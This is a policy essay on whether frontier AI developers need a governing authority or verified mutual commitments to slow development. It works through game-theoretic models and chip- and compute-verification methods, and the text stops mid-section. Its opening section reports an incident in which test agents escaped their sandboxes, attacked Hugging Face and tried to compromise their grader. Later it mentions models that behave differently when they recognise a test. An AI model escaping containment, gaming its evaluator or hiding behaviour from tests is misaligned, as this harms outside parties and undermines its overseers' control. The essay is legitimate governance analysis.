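# When frontier AI developers need a governing body and when verified commitments are enough

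## What are the two proposals, and who makes them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few other companies train the world's most capable AI systems. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers, a term that also covers any state project training models at or near the highest capability yet reached. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI was advancing faster than safety work could follow, and that the field should slow down. They were much less willing to slow down alone, because a company that does so while its rivals continue falls behind and may not make anyone safer. Each therefore wants some reason to believe that the others will slow down too.

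One proposal is a governing body, meaning a standing organisation that can make, interpret or enforce rules for developers, including rules that some of them oppose. That last condition is the most important, and it excludes any club that acts only when every member agrees.

The other remedy is a verified mutual commitment. Each developer makes a promise on condition that the others make it too, and they agree on a way to check that everyone is keeping it. No one has authority over the developers. If one breaks the promise, the others find out and may drop theirs.

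### Four jobs that often go under one name

Both proposals need someone to do four jobs, all of which people tend to call "oversight". Suppose five developers agree that none of them will use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train a single model. Rule-making means choosing that limit, deciding what counts as a single model, and revising both when engineers learn to get more out of the same chips. Monitoring means collecting chip logs and training records month after month. Verification means judging from those records whether a developer exceeded the limit. Enforcement means imposing a consequence on any developer that did.

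Monitoring and verifying an agreement can easily be separated from enforcing it. An auditor can monitor and verify well but have no power over a company that ignores the findings. Two rivals can enforce an agreement on each other by walking out of it, without a court. So asking who would enforce an agreement gives no reason to doubt that anyone could check it, and vice versa.

### How the question became urgent in 2026

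In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Agents are models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain them. About 95 percent of them ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

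OpenAI said the models had become extremely focused on solving the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They used a previously unknown flaw in network software, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. Holland & Knight know of no earlier verifiable case in which a leading laboratory lost control of a model it was testing.

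The same month, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

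One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and The Decoder counted more than 1,200. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so some of the people asking for a way to slow AI development are helping to lead it. They disagree about how to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

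On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which most of the later argument refers to. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they are doing so. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

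His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The assessors would report incidents and check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, during training as well as afterwards. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
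2. Coordination among companies in democratic countries, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight sketch what this could look like: a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer took it further. Companies could also agree to limit computing power, or the use of AI to improve AI.
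3. Global coordination, including with authoritarian governments. The easiest version would ban a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and a harder one still would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. At the far end of the ladder, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds, is a full pause.

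The first step goes further than the usual audit. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

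Amodei wants AI companies to check one another now and an authority to be established as soon as possible. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, "as that covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Because laws take time, he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, which he expects to go better with evaluators already in place, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was outlining legislation.

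Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations on the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework, ABC News reported, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk agreed with Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a different promise and a much easier one to check, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. But a promise about releases alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face,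 because the agents carried it out during an internal test and most of them ran a research model.

Some critics want neither proposal. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, telling the companies to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump himself rejected the slowdown, which matters for any plan that needs an American regulator.

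### The range between a promise and an agency

Most real proposals fall between a bare promise and a world authority. The table gives the typical form of each arrangement, but actual cases mix them.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | The developer | The developer, plus any outsider it lets in | Nobody, apart from staff, customers and the press |
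| Exchanged promises | The developers together | Each developer, from what its rivals reveal | The other developers, by dropping their own promises |
| Promises checked by a third party | The developers together | An outside evaluator with access to all of them | The other developers, once the evaluator reports a breach |
| Enforceable contract | The developers, in terms a court can apply | The parties, or an auditor the contract names | A court or arbitrator, when a party brings a claim |
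| Standards body | Expert committees, often from the industry | Auditors who certify against the standard | Customers, insurers or governments that insist on the certificate |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, often with a public regulator's approval | Its own inspectors | The organisation, by fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Public regulator | A legislature, and the regulator within the powers it receives | The regulator's inspectors, or auditors it approves | The regulator and the courts |
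| International agency | Member states, by treaty | The agency's inspectors | Usually the member states, acting on the agency's findings |

Anthropic has unilaterally promised outside observers desks and badges. Infobae's article points out that letting others watch is the only thing the company does alone. Any slowdown depends on action by other parties. Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in the lead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, as Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his commentary on the essay.

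AI developers have already exchanged many promises. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, with ten undertakings and signatories that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

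If every frontier developer took in evaluators and promised the same limits, the result would be a set of promises checked by a third party. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison works for monitoring and verification but not for enforcement, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can publish a report but cannot penalise a developer.

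A contract would make the promise enforceable in court, but in the United States a court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output under antitrust law. A standards body raises fewer antitrust concerns but usually cannot make anyone adopt its standards, and the Standards Authority now planned for AI developers faces this problem. Self-regulatory organisations can compel their members to comply. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a government commission.

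Proposals for a public regulator include Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, which Townhall mentions with disapproval. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, signed a call for UN member states to explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. These functions do not include punishment, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call.

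The useful test of whether an arrangement is a governing body is whether it can bind a developer that refuses to agree. Everything in the table from the unilateral promise to the contract binds only those who agreed to it. A standards body governs only where a law or a large customer makes its standard unavoidable. A self-regulatory organisation can bind members that voted against a decision, but a company can stay out unless the law makes membership a condition of doing business. A public regulator can bind every developer in its territory but has much less power over those outside it. An international agency's reach depends on which states join. Every arrangement in the table has a problem with non-signatories, the developers and states outside an agreement, but which non-signatories pose the problem varies by arrangement.

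### What each side claims

The case for an authority starts from the fact that a company loses ground by pausing. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a laboratory that stops for a month falls a month behind its rivals, and further behind once AI does most of the research. Companies can therefore all agree that slowing down is wise and still all refuse to go first, so someone has to set a rule for all of them at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the rule-setter should come from the industry, and points out that the company whose chief executive proposes the pacing is currently winning the race.

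Supporters of verified commitments also assume that developers are rivals who distrust one another. They argue that if each developer would slow down provided the others did, it only needs a way to see that they have. Evaluators inside every company, free to publish what they find, would provide this. Each developer could then keep its promise as long as the reports showed its rivals keeping theirs, without a governing body over them.

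## When does distrust alone stop developers from slowing down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts its analysis of AI competition from this exchange because it suggests that each company would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same.

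If a developer would slow down once it knew its rivals were doing the same, distrust is the only obstacle, and good evidence about rivals would remove it. A developer's saying so doesn't prove it, because a company that secretly hoped to keep going while its rivals paused would say the same thing. Game theorists have a standard game for each of these two kinds of developer.

### One promise, two games

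Suppose two developers each choose between holding back and racing, so each faces four possible outcomes. The illustrative numbers below measure how good each outcome is for that developer, counting profit, standing and the risk of disaster together.

| Outcome for one developer | Assurance problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 6 | 6 |
| It races while its rival holds back (T) | 5 | 10 |
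| Both race (P) | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races (S) | 0 | 0 |

In an assurance problem, each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, and refuses only because it doubts they will. Here, if its rival holds back, a developer gets 6 (R) by doing the same and 5 (T) by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If its rival races, it gets 0 (S) by holding back and 2 (P) by racing. The developer doesn't know what its rival will do, but if it gives probability p to its rival holding back, restraint is worth 6p on average and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is therefore at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. For any payoffs of this kind, the threshold is (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

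A developer that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back therefore races, because racing is worth 3.8 and restraint 3.6. If an evaluator's report raises its confidence to 70 percent, restraint is worth 4.2 and racing 4.1, so it holds back without any threat of a penalty. But the outcome in which both race is also stable. A developer that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so two companies that both want restraint can keep racing for as long as each expects the other to race.

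In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The table becomes a prisoner's dilemma when T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, rises from 5 to 10 and nothing else changes. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is now worth 2 + 8p and restraint is worth 6p, so racing is better for every possible p. Better information about the rival can't change that, and it can even strengthen the case for racing. The gain from racing over restraint is 2 + 2p, so a developer that learns its rival has definitely stopped has more reason to race than when it was unsure.

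### Which game are AI developers in?

Whether distrust alone stops developers from slowing down depends on how dangerous racing is for the developer that races. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), analyzes this with a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

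They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more from racing together than from pacing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

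The middle range is much like the assurance problem. In one example in this range, the rival races throughout. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The loss is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the race going.

People who talk about distrust tend to miss the lowest range, where firms don't want to pace and wouldn't sign an agreement however good the verification was. Verified commitments can therefore help only developers who would be better off if everyone slowed down. Firms can fall in the lowest range even when the danger to everyone else is large, because firms in the model care about a disaster only insofar as it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

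People who argue for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the prize may be smaller than racers think, that racing makes several kinds of disaster more likely, and that it encourages opponents to race as well. If this is right, T, the payoff from racing while others hold back, is lower than it looks, and some apparent prisoner's dilemmas are assurance problems.

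The answer at Davos is weak evidence either way, since giving it required no sacrifice. Rivals may also face different games. If one company thinks advanced AI is very dangerous and another thinks the danger is exaggerated, T could be 5 for the first and 10 for the second. An agreement has to keep the more tempted company from breaking it, so it is safer to plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

### How quickly must someone notice a breach?

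Cooperation is easier to sustain when a prisoner's dilemma repeats, because a developer that cheats today can lose its rivals' cooperation tomorrow. Suppose two developers promise to hold back every month, and each will go back to racing for good if it discovers that the other has broken the promise. Let d be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, and let the detection lag k be the number of months between the start of a breach and its discovery.

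A developer that keeps its promise gets R every month, which is worth R / (1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k months and P in every month after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, or after rearranging:

**d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

These examples use d = 0.9 a month. With T = 10, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. Since d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, the other developer must discover cheating within six months. With T = 30, the right-hand side is 24/28, or about 0.86, so the other developer must discover cheating within one month. If T is above 42, even a one-month delay is too long.

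The value of d reflects both a company's impatience and the chance that the race will end before a payoff arrives. A d of 0.9 a month makes a payoff a year away worth only 28 percent of the same payoff today, but even a perfectly patient company has a d of 0.9 if it sees a 10 percent chance each month of the race ending. At 0.95 the limit for T = 10 rises to 13 months, and at 0.8 it falls to three. Developers who think AI is about to transform their industry therefore need faster detection than developers who expect decades of ordinary competition.

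Inspections can deter cheating without catching every breach. If they have a fixed chance each month of finding an ongoing breach, a chance of 1 in 9 is enough when T = 10, but it has to be 2 in 3 when T = 30. Delay after discovery also weakens deterrence, because a developer that cheats keeps receiving T while its rivals argue about whether the logs show a breach.

Responding to a breach by racing permanently hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, so a cheat may expect to be forgiven. A single false alarm could also end the agreement. A milder punishment is enough if breaches are detected quickly. With T = 10, two months of racing are enough to deter a breach discovered after one month. If discovery takes three months, the punishment has to last five months.

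Fudenberg and Koh's September paper has a richer version of the same argument. Both firms pace, and if either stops pacing, both race permanently. When the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models until release. A firm that cheats can develop at full speed during the delay before release, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead after its rival responds.

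For each intermediate level of risk, there is therefore a maximum delay beyond which pacing fails. Pacing lasts regardless of the delay when risk is high enough, but no delay is short enough to sustain it when risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, and they name embedded evaluators such as METR as a way to do this.

### What if one breach wins the race?

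All of this assumes that rivals can still punish the cheat when they find out. In the simple formula, the cheat falls back to P, the same payoff as everyone else in the race. If it instead keeps part of its lead and gets W, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − W). With T = 10 and d = 0.9, raising W from 2 to 4 cuts the longest workable detection lag from six months to three, and raising it to 5 cuts it to two. When W reaches 6, the cheat does as well after being punished as it would have by keeping its promise, so no detection lag is short enough.

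A developer with a decisive lead can ignore whatever its rivals do next, so the threat of a future race doesn't deter it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a company that suddenly has cyber tools more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. They add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

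*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and finds that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, by contrast, greater risk makes pacing easier. One important difference is that their race has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up. It therefore always has something to lose and some way to respond.

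Whether real AI development has a finish line is probably the most important disagreement here. Askell and colleagues called the case for a finish line speculative and thought the race might be perpetual, with companies trying to stay ahead rather than reach a particular point. Since then, the leading companies have said that they could be close to automating AI research, which makes a runaway lead easier to imagine. But a lead creates a finish line only if, before its rivals catch up, the leader can turn it into something they can't copy, steal or resist.

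If a decisive lead is possible, rivals can respond to a secret project in time only if they detect it before it produces that lead. Suppose the project would need eight months. Rivals who discover it after two months still have six months to race, complain to a government or cut off its supplies. If it would need only six weeks, the same two-month delay means they discover it after they have lost. An agreement would then have to detect preparations for a breach or make the breach physically impossible, because punishing it afterwards would be useless.

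### Waiting for the other company to go first

Even developers in an assurance problem may fail to stop, because each would rather see the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh model this in their July paper. In their model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If firms learn of each other's stops slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

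In the version of the model with distrust, each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever happens. In the worked example, a firm's payoff is 10 if both firms stop at once, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops while its rival never does. The potential gain is so large that, if news travels almost instantly, about a 5 percent chance that the rival is rational is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Below a certain level of trust, though, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

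Between the extremes, faster news about the rival can do harm. At about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, and with fairly slow news, both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium. If news travels faster, that equilibrium breaks down, because each firm now loses little by racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. News has to become about four times faster still before stopping first is attractive and cooperation returns. The exact numbers depend on the example, but a real agreement could have the same problem. If each company promises to slow down only once it has verified that the others have, none of them will start. Either one company has to go first, or verification has to be fast enough that a company loses little by doing so.

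### Seeing a rival's strength is different from seeing it keep a promise

Older models of AI races seem to imply that companies should know less about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

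Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team is careful if its lead is wide and cuts safety to stay ahead if its lead is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams cut safety, but they seldom win. It is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help them win. The last row is an exception to the harm from full information. When there is less enmity between teams and skill matters less relative to cutting safety, full information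 is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the more capable side doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a side's chances. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Openness about capability would therefore do the most harm if AI turns out to be such a race.

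They illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, unable to check, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The truth would have reassured the Americans. Public knowledge had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957. The launch proved that the two sides were close, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. These cases make the mechanism more plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit the four combinations of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap, and many other things differed between them.

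A similar model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also links danger to how close and how hostile the rivals are. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

These models don't show that verification is dangerous. Armstrong's teams have no agreement to break, so they learn only how close the race is. A company checking an agreement needs to know whether its rival has stayed within the limit. That knowledge raises p in the assurance problem and shortens k in the repeated dilemma. An evaluator could confirm that a company used no more than the agreed amount of computing power without revealing how good the resulting model is or what techniques went into it.

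In practice, knowing whether developers are keeping a promise overlaps with knowing how close the race is. If the promise is to keep capabilities below some level, a report that every developer is just under it also reveals that the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, firms detect cheating by watching each other's capabilities, and seeing them sooner helps because a firm can respond in time. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to publish breaches promptly but keep the developers' rankings confidential. How much evaluators can learn without exposing secrets is a technical question.

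### Changing the payoffs

Trust is only one of the factors that make cooperation between developers more likely. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, list five: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Trust is p in the assurance problem, and the other four correspond to the payoffs R, S, T and P, in that order. To show how much each one matters, the table changes one payoff at a time by a single point and keeps the rest fixed.

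| Change | Confidence needed in the assurance problem (2/3 before) | Longest workable detection lag in the dilemma with T = 10 and d = 0.9 (6 months before) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint is worth more (R up 1) | 1/2 | 9 months |
| Cheating gains less (T down 1) | 1/2 | 8 months |
| A joint race is worse (P down 1) | 1/2 | 7 months |
| Being cheated costs less (S up 1) | 1/2 | 6 months |

Every kind of one-point change helps a merely distrustful developer by the same amount. For a tempted developer, making restraint more rewarding helps most. Reducing the harm of being cheated doesn't affect the detection-lag calculation, which concerns the cheater, but it may determine whether a cautious company signs at all.

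*The IAEA Solution* proposes raising R through a pact in which the lagging rival promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because either side would lose something it values by leaving. But when technological supremacy is very valuable, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

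Outsiders can also lower T. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. So an outside authority can make it easier for rivals to keep a promise to each other, even if it plays no part in enforcing that promise.

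Whether distrust alone stops companies from slowing down also depends on what they promise. Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they stress that companies could do this while competing hard on everything else. A company that secretly skips some safety tests may save a few weeks, while one that secretly ignores a limit on the pace of research may get a generation of models ahead. A promise to limit the pace of research therefore has a much higher T, and violations need to be detected much faster.

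### Groups that punished their own cheats

The idea that rivals could enforce their own promises goes against an old assumption. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that covenants without the sword are but words, and much political theory still assumes that people can't credibly commit to resisting strong temptation unless an outsider enforces the commitment. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Their participants shared a common-pool resource, where one person's use subtracts from what is available to others (Ostrom, *Reformulating the Commons*). A fishery is the usual example. Each participant gained by taking more, but all lost if everyone did.

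*Covenants With and Without a Sword* compares laboratory groups that could talk and choose their own sanctions with groups that could not. Groups that could do both were able to keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. An earlier version of the paper also points to evidence from outside the laboratory, where fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments.

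Frontier developers resemble these groups in some ways. They are few, their leaders know one another, and they expect to deal with one another again. They can talk, within the limits of antitrust law. If they could also choose graduated penalties, such as a payment or a temporary loss of access to shared safety research, they wouldn't have to rely on the threat of an all-out race.

The differences between these cases and AI development are more worrying. A herder can count his neighbour's animals, but a company can train a model for months before anyone outside sees it. New companies and foreign states can also enter the AI race without having agreed to anything, whereas the group in a laboratory experiment is closed. Finally, a developer that breaks an agreement for a short time could gain control of the whole field, which a fisherman can't do by overfishing for one season.

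One cheat could also do more harm among AI companies than among herders sharing a pasture. If one herder in ten grazes too many animals, the pasture suffers a little, and the other nine can tolerate it while they deal with him. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced firm, so nine careful companies would do little to protect themselves from a reckless tenth that was ahead of them. AI companies would therefore have much less room than self-governing groups like the herders to catch cheats slowly and forgive them often.

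## What can rivals verify about each other's AI development?

An agreement among AI companies depends on what they can find out about one another and how soon. Three technical reports describe most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how to locate AI chips, rule out a large training run on known chips, and confirm that test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks, each of which could in principle detect cheating on its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

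All three mostly deal with governments checking other governments, so they cover cheating by someone with the resources of a state. Rival companies in the same country have an easier task in one respect, because a company that secretly built a huge data centre would have to hide it from its own government, power supplier and investors as well as its rivals. It could much more easily hide work done in a known data centre.

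### Which promises are easy to check?

A commitment is easier to check if breaking it takes a lot of equipment. The table lists commitments from most to least visible to the verifier (whoever does the checking).

| Commitment | What a verifier could examine | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold no more than an agreed number of chips | Factory and sales records, satellite images, the chips themselves | Some chips never entered the records |
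| Train no model with more than an agreed amount of computation | Records of what each chip did, and readings that confirm them | The run takes place at a hidden site, or in pieces |
| Use a data centre only to serve users | Power use and traffic between chips | Training resembles permitted work |
| Run agreed safety tests before release | The tested model and the released model | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
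| Don't use a model to build its successor | What staff ask the model to do, and the code it writes | Research looks like ordinary programming |
| Don't research certain algorithms | Research plans, code and what employees report | Many experiments need only a few chips |

Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

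### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues build their scheme on bookkeeping. Each developer declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it uses them for, and the verifier tries to answer four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did its known data centres do anything else?
4. Does it have large groups of chips that it hasn't declared?

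A rival that cheats will exploit whichever of the four questions the verifier is worst at answering, so good answers to the other three don't make up for a bad one. Baker and colleagues count chips rather than electricity or code because electricity has many other uses and code takes up almost no space.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and has promised not to use more than 10^26 operations to train any one model. If each chip delivers 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. The developer has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95 percent of them, 3.6 million are unaccounted for each month, and the developer would need about 19 months to complete a forbidden run with those hours. If the verifier can account for only 80 percent, the developer would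 need less than five months.

The verifier therefore only has to explain enough hours that too few are left for a breach. Scher and Thiergart expect a compliant data centre to make this argument. But the share of hours that can go unexplained depends on how much computation a breach takes. If a forbidden model took only a ninth as much, the same 5 percent of unexplained hours would be enough to produce it in about two months.

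### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A verifier could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later confirm that it is still where its owner claims.

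Rivals can check each other's registered data centres by sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately. Inspectors would learn the size and layout of the data centre but wouldn't need to see any code. The method fails if chips leave between visits or never reached the registered site.

The other way is for the chip to answer coded signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby, and the owner reveals only its approximate location. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods, classes the software version of this one as near-term, and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that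 identifies the chip, because another machine can then answer for it.

Chips that developers bought before the register began are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still miss around a million chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located just 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and used only public sources.

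### How large would a secret training run have to be?

A rival that cheats with fewer chips is harder to detect but takes longer to finish a training run. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 operations would take on different numbers of chips, and how long it would take if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a ninth. It assumes the chips work without interruption. The judgements on visibility come from Koopmanschap and Barten and assume nobody is trying to hide the site.

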